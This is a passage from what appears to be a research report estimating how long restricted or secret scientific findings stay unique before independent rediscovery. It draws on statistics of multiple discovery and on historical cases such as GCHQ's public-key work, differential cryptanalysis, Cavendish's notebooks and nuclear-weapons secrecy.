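Some of Li and colleagues' examples show how broad an ancestor can be. John Nash's 1951 paper on non-cooperative games displaced the book by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern that founded game theory. Many later results in game theory could displace that book without resembling Nash's work. The method works better for a narrow ancestor such as Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's incorrect model of DNA, because a paper that displaced it would almost certainly be about the structure of DNA.

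The method can also miss real multiples. Kim and colleagues examined two papers from November 1974, in which teams led by Burton Richter and Samuel Ting announced the same new particle. The papers cited each other, so later authors who cited both seemed to be citing a discovery and its older source. This lowered the papers' disruption scores to −0.11 and −0.64. Peter Higgs's 1964 paper on how particles acquire mass scored −0.27 because it cited the paper by François Englert and Robert Brout, who had reached the idea independently. Their paper scored 0.15. Li and colleagues kept only papers that scored above 0.2. Their scores came from a different database, but if these four papers scored similarly there, the selection would have excluded two of the most famous multiples in modern physics.

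Checking papers by hand gives a better idea of how far citation methods can be trusted. Kim and colleagues used their neural network to match each of many physics papers with the paper whose later influence was most similar, and kept 18,417 pairs published in the same year. They then read the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. In 34, the authors acknowledged an independent discovery by the other team. In another 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers, and the remaining 16 fit neither description.

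Kim and colleagues count the first two groups as simultaneous discoveries, which gives a success rate of 80%. Only the independent cases, which make up 43%, are relevant to forecasting rediscovery. The true share may be a little higher, because some authors may not have acknowledged a rival. If the share were similar in Li and colleagues' groups, more than half of their apparent multiples would not be independent discoveries, but nobody has checked this.

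### What counts as the same discovery?

Citation methods share a problem that historians had already argued about for decades. In a 1959 essay, Thomas Kuhn examined the law of conservation of energy, a standard example of a multiple, and concluded that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation", as Whitty quotes him. In Kuhn's view, several people had quickly produced the experimental and conceptual pieces from which others soon assembled the theory.

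The number of discoverers in Kuhn's example depends on how much someone must have achieved to count as one. Mayer, Joule, Colding and Helmholtz announced the general principle of energy conservation in the 1840s, with numerical applications. Another four had stated that heat and mechanical work convert into each other at a fixed rate. Kuhn's list grows to twelve, without any new historical evidence, if it is enough to have believed that all natural forces are forms of a single one.

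Students of technology made similar objections. The economist Jacob Schmookler argued in 1966 that Ogburn and Thomas had often confused a general type of invention with a particular one, counting different devices as one invention because they shared a name. Edward Constant, a historian of technology, found in 1978 that inventors of steam turbines and water wheels had produced various designs that developed alongside each other. The economist Don Patinkin argued in 1983 that a writer should count as the discoverer of an idea only if it was the central message of the work. He therefore denied that other economists had anticipated Keynes's theory of employment.

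Merton later defended a more practical standard, under which two discoveries are the same if the people involved or informed colleagues judge them functionally equivalent. This allows for differences in wording and method. It also makes the count depend on people with something at stake, since scientists have reason to see a rival's work as the same when they are claiming priority and as different when they are accused of copying.

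Another reply is to count smaller, more precise units. Whitty suggests that mathematicians can count individual theorems instead of whole theories. One of the clearest examples is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence that appears in formulas for sums of powers. Takakazu Seki's account appeared in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli's in Switzerland in 1713, both posthumously. Historians who examined possible contacts between the two cultures concluded that the discoveries were independent. It would be hard to argue that two people who wrote down the same unusual sequence of numbers had discovered different things.

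Theorems do not entirely remove the difficulty of counting discoveries. Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow receive credit for a founding result about which computing problems are hard, but Levin's version was only roughly equivalent to Cook's. Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson reported a theorem about the maximum flow through a network in 1954, and Anton Kotzig independently proved a restricted version in 1956. That same year, Claude Shannon and his colleagues wrote that communication engineers seemed to have accepted the theorem without proof for some time. The flow theorem therefore has one known discovery, two, or many, depending on whether partial proofs or unproved beliefs count.

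A looser definition raises the measured rate of multiples both by adding multiples and by reducing the number of separate discoveries. If three pairs among 100 papers report identical results, the papers contain 97 separate discoveries, of which three, or 3%, are multiples. If the judges also accept 12 other pairs whose results share only a general idea, the same papers contain 85 discoveries, of which 15, or 18%, are multiples.

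Schmookler's and Constant's objections are much weaker for a restricted finding, because a second method is as dangerous as the first. Kuhn's objection still applies, because people who each hold one piece of a dangerous method cannot yet use it. But an outsider who reads all the pieces might put them together, so a holder of the finding should not ignore partial rediscoveries. Patinkin's requirement is also useful, because somebody who reaches a dangerous result in passing and does not notice what it means is no immediate threat, though a reader of the same paper may notice.

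### Who the lists leave out

Famous discoveries dominate the lists because historians study them most and their discoverers left biographies and letters. They also tend to have more rivals than ordinary discoveries, as the previous section showed, so the lists make multiples look more common than they are.

Priority disputes also affect which multiples historians find. Of the 36 multiples in Merton and Barber's sample that dated from before 1700, 92% had led to a serious fight over who was first. The share fell to 72% in the eighteenth century and to 33% in the first half of the twentieth. Merton suggested that it fell because scientists had come to expect others to make the same discoveries. But a fight leaves pamphlets and angry letters for historians to find, while two people who amicably shared the credit might escape notice. Some of the decline could therefore be due to better records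 of quiet cases in recent times, in which case the lists are missing many multiples from earlier centuries.

Other co-discoverers are missing from the lists because they did not publish. Some abandoned their work after learning that someone else had made the discovery first, and a few, such as the physicist Henry Cavendish, kept important results to themselves. The problem is probably worse for technology. Bikard observes on INSEAD Knowledge that several teams cannot share the credit there as they can in science. All these omissions make rediscovery look rarer than it is.

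The lists also omit everyone who looked for a discovery and failed to make it. This makes success seem more certain than it was, although it does not change the number of multiples. A compiler would record a doublet whether two of three searchers succeeded or two of three hundred, but the first case would suggest that the next capable team will probably succeed, and the second that it probably won't.

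Contact between supposedly independent discoverers has the opposite effect to hidden rivals, because it makes copying look like a multiple discovery. The copying can be unintentional. Merton discusses cryptomnesia, in which someone remembers an idea but forgets having met it before, and so thinks it is new. In 1956 the statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author published a textbook that numbered each table by its page. An economist then told Wallis that a 1932 handbook had done the same. Wallis was almost certain that this handbook was on a shelf in his office, left there by a predecessor. He could not remember opening it, but he could not rule out having seen the system there and forgotten. If Wallis could not tell whether his own idea was independent, a historian working from published books would have little chance of doing so.

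Discoverers who had no contact with each other may still have depended on the same earlier advance, which Whitty calls an "unlocking idea". In 2005 three mathematicians made a breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers after almost twenty years of stalemate, and in 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard independently built on it to make further advances. Such discoveries still count as independent here, but their timing is not random, because a single publication raised everyone's chances at once. If a restricted finding depended on a recent public advance, others can build on that advance too, so an average taken over centuries of science is likely to make rediscovery seem further off than it is.

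## How can a rate of simultaneous discovery be turned into a waiting time?

To estimate how long a finding will stay unique, a forecaster has to assume how likely someone else is to publish it in each year after the first discovery. Clancy makes the simplest assumption, that this chance stays the same every year.

### Clancy's calculation

Clancy imagines a researcher who needs a year to take an idea from conception to publication and has a 2% to 3% chance of being scooped during that year. If the researcher drops the idea and the chance that somebody else publishes it stays at 2% a year, the chance that nobody has published it after 20 years is 0.98^20, or about 67%. At 3% a year, it is 0.97^20, or about 54%. The median wait is 34 years at 2% and 23 years at 3%.

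For important ideas, Clancy tries a rate of 10% a year. The chance that nobody publishes a given idea within 20 years then drops to 12%, and the median wait drops to less than seven years.

These results depend heavily on how long the project takes. If the researcher needs two years and has the same 2% to 3% chance of being scooped over the whole period, the yearly risk is about half as large. The chance that nobody else publishes within 20 years rises to between 74% and 82%, and the median wait doubles to between 46 and 69 years.

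The protein data need a correction in the opposite direction. Clancy's range draws partly on the 2.9% of structural biology projects that lost a race, but Hill and Stein measured that risk only over the two to six months that usually pass between deposit and release. A 2.9% risk is equivalent to 5.7% a year if the period is six months, or 16% a year if it is two. At those rates, between 3% and 31% of findings would stay unique for 20 years, far fewer than Clancy's 54% to 67%.

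First protein structures had a rival more often, about 7% of the time. The same conversion gives a yearly rate of 14% to 35% and a median wait of 1.6 to 4.8 years. The slower end seems more likely. By the rough estimate given earlier, another team had at least collected its data for about 20% of first structures, and teams typically deposit a structure one to two years after collecting data. If 20% of findings have a second discoverer within two years, the yearly rate is about 11%.

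### When findings have different rates

Using one average rate for all findings makes them look less likely to stay unique than they are. Suppose 90% of findings have a 2% yearly chance of rediscovery and the other 10% have a 30% chance. The average at the start is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%.

If every finding had a constant 4.8% rate, about 37% would still be unique after 20 years. In the mixed population the share is

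0.9 × 0.98^20 + 0.1 × 0.70^20 ≈ 0.60,

or 60%. The difference arises because others soon rediscover the sought-after findings, and the obscure ones that remain have a low rate.

| Years since first discovery | Still unique if all have a 4.8% rate | Still unique in the mixed population | Average yearly rate among those left in the mixed population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 78% | 83% | 2.6% |
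| 10 | 61% | 74% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 37% | 60% | 2.0% |

Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give a general formula for this effect. If a share π of the survivors has rate μ₁ and the rest have rate μ₂, the average rate is

πμ₁ + (1 − π)μ₂.

As members of the high-rate group drop out, π shrinks and the average falls towards the lower rate. In one of their examples, released prisoners are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This could happen even if no individual's risk changed, because those most likely to reoffend would do so early. Similarly, a low rediscovery rate among old secrets does not show that secrets become safer with age.

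The median wait is 29 years for the mixed population but under two years for the sought-after findings. Someone who relied on the overall median would badly overestimate the wait for a sought-after finding, so the holder needs to know which group a finding belongs to.

Famous inventions seem to belong mostly to the high-rate group. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examined about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, more than one person had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or succeeded, and 72 (38%) had multiple successes or near-successes. Clancy's upper estimate for ordinary patents is 8% over a decade, but the 38% cannot be converted into a yearly rate because the count had no fixed time limit.

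### Are rival searches independent?

A constant rate also implies that one year's failures reveal nothing about the next year's chances. This is doubtful if the same people keep trying the same methods. *Collaborative Principle Evolution via Evidence Transfer for Scientific Discovery* (2026) states the favourable case formally, for a search with several parallel branches. If branch *j* has a chance λ_j of success in each round, and the branches succeed or fail independently, the chance that none has succeeded after *t* rounds is

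∏(1 − λ_j)^*t*.

When the chances are small and similar, running *K* branches shortens the expected wait by a factor of about *K*.

For example, if ten independent teams each have a 1% chance per year of making a discovery, the chance that at least one of them makes it in a given year is 9.6%. The chance that all ten fail for 20 years is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

Now suppose that all ten use the same method, and that there is an even chance that this method cannot solve the problem at all. If it can, each team has a 2% chance a year. Each team's average chance is still 1%, but the probability that nobody succeeds in 20 years is

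0.5 + 0.5 × 0.98^200 ≈ 0.51.

Correlated attempts have raised it from 13% to 51%. Human researchers in the same field learn from the same textbooks and use similar instruments, so their attempts are probably somewhat correlated.

When a recent advance sets off a cluster of discoveries, the chance of rediscovery may fall once the initial excitement passes. A rate measured close to the first discovery would then be too high for later years.

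### How publication hides long waits

Most of the evidence covers short gaps because once one team publishes a result, others can no longer discover it independently. The Protein Data Bank releases a structure after a year even if the team never publishes a paper, so the archive cannot show whether a rival would have reached an undisclosed structure in the third year or the tenth.

Statisticians often deal with censoring by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which counts only the cases still under observation at each stage. Suppose 100 teams have unpublished results. Rivals reach three of these results in the first six months, after which 77 other teams publish. In the next six months rivals reach one of the remaining 20. Simply dividing four rediscoveries by 100 would suggest that 96% of results stay unique for a year. But 77 of them were no longer secret in the second half of the year. The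 Kaplan–Meier estimate multiplies the chances of escaping rediscovery in each period:

97/100 × 19/20 ≈ 0.92.

This method works only if teams that publish early face the same risk of rediscovery as those that don't. That is probably false in structural biology, where Hill and Stein found that teams faced more competition for the more promising structures and completed them faster. The results that stay unpublished longest are therefore likely to have fewer teams competing for them, so the estimator would underestimate the risk of keeping a sought-after finding secret for a long time.

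Mathematical conjectures, statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved, avoid part of this problem because mathematicians can keep working on them until somebody settles them. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* applied the Kaplan–Meier estimator to conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia. The results closely fitted an exponential curve, which is the shape a constant rate produces. Half the conjectures remained open after 117 years, which implies a rate of about 0.6% a year.

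*On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures* (Hisano and Sornette, 2012) studied 144 conjectures, of which 60 had been settled, and estimated that conjectures were settled at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a median wait of 69 years. But three other curves fitted about as well, so the data could not establish that the rate was constant. The number of mathematicians had also grown, and the list probably left out many conjectures proved within a few years or decades. Both studies also measure the wait for a first solution to a famous problem, which is likely to be longer than the wait between a first discovery and a second.

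Forecasters can overestimate the chance of a discovery by a given date if they ignore unsolved problems. In 2010, *New Scientist* published an estimate of about a 50% chance that the P versus NP problem would be solved by 2024. The problem asks whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. The estimate used 18 solved mathematical problems and left out open ones. Hisano and Sornette included open problems and got 41%.

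Even this was probably too high. A constant 1% a year gives a 41% chance of a solution over the 53 years from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem. But by 2012 the problem had gone unsolved for 41 years, and the same rate gives only about an 11% chance over the remaining 12. Someone who has kept a finding secret for ten years should likewise calculate the risk of rediscovery from today, not from the date of discovery.

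Clancy's calculation assumes that other people continue to search after the first finder drops out, but they may lose interest even when the result is withheld. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), which found that the First World War cut citations to the other side's papers by 85%. The titles of papers from the two sides also grew less similar each year until the war ended. Withholding a result might have a milder effect of this kind, since outsiders can't build on it and may turn to other questions.

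### Why the rate can rise

A missing piece of public knowledge can keep the rediscovery rate near zero until someone supplies it. *The speed of information propagation in the scientific network distorts biomedical research* models this with links between genes, compounds and diseases. One published paper showed that the compound isopropanol increases the activity of a gene, and another linked that gene to kidney disease. Together, the two papers allowed someone to discover a link between isopropanol and kidney disease.

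Suppose a restricted finding depends on one fact that nobody has published. Each year there is a 10% chance that someone publishes it, and from the following year there is a 20% chance each year that someone uses it to reach the finding. If the finding has not already been rediscovered, the chance that it will be in a given year is zero in the first year, 2% in the second and about 8% in the tenth. A holder of the finding who extrapolated from the first few years would greatly overestimate the time until rediscovery.

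The history of technology offers some support for this pattern. Marginal Revolution's *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026) describes how Brian Potter used the language model Claude to examine whether people could have made a wide range of inventions earlier. Most could not have come much earlier. Powered flight needed a light, powerful engine, which became available around 1880, so it was not feasible until the late 1880s. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. A delay of about 15 years is short in the history of technology, but that many years of secrecy could give defenders plenty of time.

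A new research tool can raise the rate for many findings at once. Scientific American reports that, within a few months, mathematicians began using language models to resolve problems posed by Paul Erdős, some of them open for decades. Most of the early help was literature search, which could find only published results. But the models also combined known theorems into new solutions, and in at least two cases they produced an original proof of an unsolved problem with little human help.

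As Bostrom observed, news that a result is possible can also raise the rate of discovery. Suppose each of ten groups would have a 3% chance per year of finding a result if it tried, but only one thinks the result is worth the effort. The median wait is then 23 years. If all ten try after hearing that the result is possible, the chance that at least one succeeds rises to 26% a year, assuming they work independently, and the median wait falls to just over two years.

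The invention of vulcanised rubber shows how a visible success can attract a rival. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Thomas Hancock apparently began working on the process only after obtaining a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber, which he then reverse-engineered. The sample proved that the process was possible, but it also gave Hancock clues about how it worked. His success therefore does not show how much it would have helped to know only that the process was possible, and it was not strictly a rediscovery.

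### The range of waits

The human data support very different waits for different kinds of finding:

| Kind of finding | Yearly rate | Median wait | Chance of rediscovery within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patented invention | 0.8% | 86 years | 2% |
| Typical scientific idea, on Clancy's assumptions | 2–3% | 23–34 years | 6–9% |
| Important idea, on Clancy's assumptions | 10% | 7 years | 27% |
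| First structure of a protein | 14–35% | 1.6–4.8 years | 35–73% |

The patent rate is Clancy's 8% per decade spread evenly over ten years, and the 10% for important ideas is illustrative, not measured. All four rows assume a constant rate. A median wait of about two to seven years is a reasonable starting range for a well-defined question that many specialists already want to answer. For an accidental discovery in a neglected area, the median could be several decades. A new tool or an announcement could make either estimate much too long.

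## How long did findings stay unique when they were kept secret?

When a result is kept secret instead of published, other people can go on searching for it. Historians who later see the secret papers can work out how long those people took to find it. Good dates exist for only a handful of cases, mostly in cryptography and physics.

### Public-key cryptography

In the 1960s cryptographers assumed that two people had to share a secret key before they could exchange coded messages. Delivering those keys was difficult for the armed forces. James Ellis, who worked at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody looked for a way to avoid sharing keys because it seemed so clearly impossible. He changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report. It described how the person receiving a call could mask the caller's words by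 adding noise to the line, then subtract the noise, so the two people needed no shared secret.

In January 1970 Ellis proved that the same thing was possible in principle for written messages, but his proof used look-up tables far too large to build. He was weak in number theory and left the practical method to others. Clifford Cocks joined GCHQ in 1973, soon after finishing a mathematics degree, and had a method by November. In *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), the receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and sends out the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the primes, which are very hard to recover from it. Malcolm Williamson described a different method two months later, in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* (1974). He then thought of a simpler one, in which two people exchange numbers openly and each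 use what they receive to calculate the same secret key.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers publishing openly, proposed public-key cryptography (the modern name for Ellis's idea) in June 1976. Their paper that November included Williamson's simpler method. In April 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described RSA, which includes Cocks's method as a special case. Outsiders therefore matched GCHQ's main results within about seven years of Ellis's proof.

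They seem to have done so without help. Campbell, in *Going to War over Prime Numbers* (1999), reports that Diffie first heard of earlier secret work in the early 1980s, from remarks by the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). GCHQ's dates are less certain. The agency released its papers as web pages in December 1997 and would not supply copies of the originals, which the historian of mathematics Judith Field called "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie nevertheless accepts GCHQ's claim. The least certain date is for Williamson's simpler method. He wrote it up in August 1976, two months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper, and we have only Ellis's word that Williamson had thought of it much earlier.

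GCHQ took three years and ten months to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, but open researchers took only ten months to get from Diffie and Hellman's first paper to RSA. The most likely reason is that publication put the question before many more people, while GCHQ had to wait for a recruit with the right training. The hard part seems to have been realising that the question was worth asking. If outsiders start asking the question behind a restricted finding, they may rediscover it much sooner than its years of secrecy suggest.

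Despite its head start, GCHQ missed one family of public-key methods, according to Ellis. Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented it in October 1977, although the methods later proved weak. GCHQ also made little use of the methods it did find. Williamson wrote that he had "come to doubt the whole theory" and needed help from someone who knew more number theory, but he could not ask anyone outside the agency. In this case the second discoverers had far more effect on the world than the first. Campbell reports, for example, that a leading American designer of systems for checking arms treaties learned of the idea from *Scientific American* and started work immediately.

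### Differential cryptanalysis

Outsiders took much longer to find a method of attacking ciphers that IBM researchers knew by 1974. The researchers were designing the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that became a US national standard in 1977. In this method, now called differential cryptanalysis, an attacker has a machine encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for patterns in how the outputs differ. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, explains that he and his colleagues strengthened DES against the attack and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. The attack worked against many ciphers, and publishing it would have weakened the American lead in cryptography.

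Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the method in 1988. That year Bert den Boer published an attack on FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT, that used some of the same ideas. Sean Murphy published the full method in 1990 as part of an attack on a newer version of FEAL, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. At least three sets of researchers had all or part of the method within about two years, after 14 years without a known rediscovery.

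A constant yearly rate would make that pattern unlikely. FEAL may have helped cause it by giving researchers a cipher on which the method worked well. Before FEAL, anyone who wanted to study a prominent public cipher would naturally have chosen DES, which IBM had designed to resist this attack. That resistance probably also made the attack harder to notice.

Outsiders took more than a decade to identify the attack, even though they had a reason to look for weaknesses in DES. IBM had published the whole cipher except the reasons for its design, and many people suspected that it withheld those reasons to hide a deliberate weakness. Researchers even worked out several of the secret design rules from the published tables, but they still did not identify the attack that the design defended against.

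The 14 years may not be the true rediscovery lag, though. The NSA understood what was at stake, which suggests that its own cryptographers may already have known the method. If so, IBM was the second discoverer, and the lag between the NSA's discovery and IBM's could have been short. The delay did work well for DES. The attack was impractical when it became public because it needed more than a million billion bytes of messages chosen by the attacker.

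### Cavendish's notebooks

Henry Cavendish, the eighteenth-century physicist, left many electrical discoveries unpublished, though not because he thought them dangerous. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, Merton pointed out that other people made many of the same discoveries even though Cavendish's work was still unknown after his death. James Clerk Maxwell published the electrical papers in 1879.

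Henry Cavendish's unpublished findings stayed unique for widely varying lengths of time. In the early 1770s he established how the force between electric charges weakens with distance, and Charles-Augustin de Coulomb published the law in 1785. Cavendish also compared how different insulating materials affect the storage of charge, and Michael Faraday made the same comparison in 1837. In 1781 Cavendish found that an electric current grows in proportion to the voltage driving it. Georg Ohm published this relationship, now called Ohm's law, in 1827.

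Coulomb probably rediscovered his law soon after Cavendish because the question was already public. Joseph Priestley had suggested the same law in print in 1767. Ohm's law was much harder to find with the instruments of the time. Cavendish had no steady source of current and judged the strength of a discharge by the shock it gave him. Alessandro Volta invented the battery in 1800, so other researchers lacked even a basic tool for the work for the first 19 of the 46 years.

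### What missing papers told Soviet physicists

Early in 1939, physicists knew that a neutron could split a uranium nucleus, and some wondered whether the split released more neutrons that could keep the process going. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Leo Szilard tried to persuade colleagues in several countries to withhold the answer. Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris and the group around Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University detected the extra neutrons within weeks of each other. The Columbia group asked a journal to delay the group's papers, but the attempt at secrecy failed when the French team published.

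Only the Columbia group was carrying out an experiment similar to the one by Joliot's team, which had assumed that scientists everywhere were working on the question. Structural biologists likewise overestimate their chance of being scooped. Still, one rival group was enough to keep the French finding from being unique.

Physicists then began to withhold more of their findings. Over about nine months, from June 1939 to February 1940, groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union each concluded, without publishing, that a self-sustaining nuclear reactor was possible under certain conditions. The discovery of fission had led them all to the same question. Weart also lists three unpublished findings from spring 1940 and names only one group for each, though his list is partial.

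American physicists were censoring themselves fairly thoroughly by mid-1940. Bernstein's *Secrets* gives the example of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's group discovered that December. The group submitted letters to a journal, but the details weren't published until after the war.

This silence helped alert Soviet physicists to the weapons work. In 1940 Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak reported that uranium sometimes splits without any neutron hitting it, and American physicists did not respond. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet programme's leader, recalling that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. In 1942 Flerov, by then an army lieutenant, looked through recent foreign journals and saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared. According to Scientific Russia's *В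 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume.

Flerov learned from the missing papers only that the question mattered, so later Soviet findings could still count as rediscovery. But according to the Wilson Center, Stalin also had intelligence reports about the British and American project when he started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943. The first Soviet bomb test, in 1949, relied heavily on stolen information, so the four years between it and the first American test don't show how long independent rediscovery would have taken.

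Flerov could notice the gap because journals had been full of fission papers until shortly before. Outsiders have much less to notice when a holder withholds one unexpected result in a field where little is published than when a whole community stops publishing at once.

### Thermonuclear weapons and the Nth Country Experiment

Five states tested thermonuclear weapons, which are far more powerful than the fission bombs of 1945, over a period of 16 years:

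| State | First fission test | First thermonuclear test | Years between them | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | November 1952 | 7.3 | – |
| Soviet Union | August 1949 | November 1955 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1957 | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| China | October 1964 | June 1967 | 2.7 | 14.6 |
| France | February 1960 | August 1968 | 8.5 | 15.8 |

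The length of the Soviet lag depends on what counts as the same weapon. Some historians count a less powerful Soviet device from August 1953, which would shorten the lag to nine months.

None of the later programmes was fully independent, because after 1952 everyone knew that such a weapon was possible. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, had also passed on American ideas from before the Americans found the approach that worked. British scientists had taken part in the wartime bomb project, and the Soviet Union helped China's nuclear programme until about 1960. According to later French accounts, a British official hinted to the French in 1967 which of their own ideas to pursue.

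The test dates also record when each state had built a bomb, which takes factories and materials as well as knowledge. China tested a fission bomb more than four years after France but tested a thermonuclear bomb more than a year before France did. This probably reflects the two governments' priorities more than when their physicists first had the right idea.

In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore began the Nth Country Experiment to isolate the part of building a bomb that depends on knowledge. It asked a few physicists with recent doctorates and no weapons experience to design a fission bomb using only public information. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a paper design that the laboratory's experts judged credible, but they had built nothing. They were working on a redacted finding, since they knew from the start that a bomb could work. They also had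 two decades of published physics to draw on and could ask the laboratory how the tests they proposed would have turned out.

A less formal effort took only months. Physics Today (2012) recounts that in autumn 1945 William Stephens and eight young colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania held seminars on the physics of the bomb. They started with a published report and extrapolated wherever they felt able. By early 1946 they had compiled their notes into a book manuscript. Both cases suggest that a holder who admits that a result exists and publishes its background should plan for at most a few years of protection against trained people.

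### Scientists cut off from one another

Wars and closed borders have sometimes kept whole scientific communities from learning about each other's work. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) used the entry stamps in Harvard's library to measure how much the First World War delayed journals. One German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven between 1915 and 1918.

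The 85% fall in citations across the divide, mentioned earlier, was for recent research. Citations to the enemy's pre-war papers did not fall similarly, so scientists were probably unaware of the new work rather than refusing to credit it. The titles of the two sides' papers also became less similar, by half a standard deviation relative to papers from the same country, which would be surprising if each side had quickly repeated the other's discoveries. But titles are a crude guide and cannot show whether any particular discovery was made twice.

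Isolation also made scientists discover less. American biochemists, who had relied on leading research from the other side in World War I, published about 30% less after 1914 relative to American biologists, who had relied on domestic research. Withholding a single result from an open field does little to slow rediscovery in this way, because potential rediscoverers can still read everything else.

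The Cold War separated mathematicians for much longer. Soviet authorities opened letters from abroad, controlled travel and required special permission to publish in other countries. In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran (2012) show that the two communities developed differently. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. In the 1950s American mathematicians built up a large body of work on the topology of manifolds, a branch of geometry. Soviet mathematicians never replicated it, which Borjas and Doran attribute to the lack of a comparable founder in the Soviet Union.

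Some of the gaps lasted decades. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years, and had asked everyone in America who might help, before a Soviet visitor told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems. After 1990, the share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled. Even the share going to papers from before the Soviet collapse rose to 40% above its previous trend.

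Clancy takes these gaps as evidence that an idea can be within reach for decades without anyone finding it. He also notes that, if his rates of 2% to 3% a year were literally true, complete isolation would leave most Soviet ideas unknown in America. Suppose that the two communities were fully separate for 40 years and that Soviet mathematicians produced ideas at a steady pace. With a yearly rate *r*, the share of those ideas that Americans would not have found by the end is

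(1 − (1 − *r*)^40) / (−40 ln(1 − *r*)),

which is 69% at 2% and 58% at 3%. Nobody has checked a sample of Soviet theorems to see whether this is right. Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the arrival of Soviet mathematicians greatly increased the total amount of mathematics, but that concerns how much people published, not how much of it was new to Americans.

The separation was also incomplete. Americans had been translating Soviet journals since 1949, though this did not always prevent duplicate discoveries. Soviet rockets detected a radiation belt around the Earth in 1959, and reports appeared in English in 1960 and 1961. In January 1962, NASA announced the same belt as a new discovery by a satellite launched the previous August. The lag was only two or three years because both countries had just begun sending instruments into the same region.

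### Wartime secrecy orders

Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, estimates that the US patent office issued about 11,200 orders during the Second World War requiring inventors to keep their inventions secret, covering roughly one in every 25 applications. Specialists from four government agencies reviewed the applications that examiners passed on, and an objection from any one agency was enough for a secrecy order. The office lifted nearly all the remaining orders on 30 November 1945.

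Gross tested whether the policy had kept information from spreading by searching other patents and millions of scanned books for new technical words, such as "radar" and "penicillin", from the titles of secret patents. Until 1945 these words were no more common than new words from other patents, but after the war their use jumped and stayed high. This is good evidence that the orders prevented disclosure, but weak evidence that nobody repeated the inventions, because a second inventor who applied for a patent would probably have received a secrecy order too.

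Secrecy may also have discouraged people from working on related problems. Firms that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other areas until at least 1960. Patents that had been secret for longer received fewer citations from later ones, which Gross interprets as a sign that follow-on inventions were never made. If rival firms reacted in the same way, the orders would have lowered the rediscovery rate as well as hiding the results.

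Gross did not measure that rate, but it might be possible to do so from the records. They identify 8,475 of the secret applications, whether or not anyone else had the same idea. A researcher could look for independent applications that claimed the same inventions before the orders ended. Some files may also record foreign rediscoveries, because officials could cancel an order early if they learned that the enemy had comparable technology. Such a study could cover only about five years of secrecy, but it would have a full count of secrets, which the famous cases lack.

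### How much a few cases can support

The documented lags range from weeks to about 60 years:

| Finding | First known discovery | Next known discovery | Lag | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra neutrons from fission | Paris or Columbia, early 1939 | The other team, early 1939 | Weeks | Secrecy had barely begun |
| Williamson's simpler method | GCHQ, 1974–1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months to 2.8 years | He wrote it up late |
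| Radiation belt | Soviet Union, 1959 | United States, 1961–1962 | 2–3 years | The first result was public |
| Thermonuclear weapon | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3.1 years | Espionage and knowledge of success |
| Cocks's method (RSA) | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3.4 years | GCHQ released only copies |
| Principle of public-key cryptography | GCHQ, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6.4 years | GCHQ released only copies |
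| Law of electric force | Cavendish, early 1770s | Coulomb, 1785 | About 12 years | Priestley had suggested it |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1988–1990 | 14–16 years | The NSA may have been first |
| Ohm's law | Cavendish, 1781 | Ohm, 1827 | 46 years | The battery arrived in between |
| Effect of insulators on stored charge | Cavendish, 1770s | Faraday, 1837 | About 60 years | Approximate starting date |

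Several of these figures are probably too high, because the second discoverers had their results before they published. Someone else may also have made the same discovery in secret. The NSA's director claimed that his agency had found public-key methods in the early 1970s. Campbell thinks it more likely that the British had shared their methods with the NSA, but outsiders haven't been able to check.

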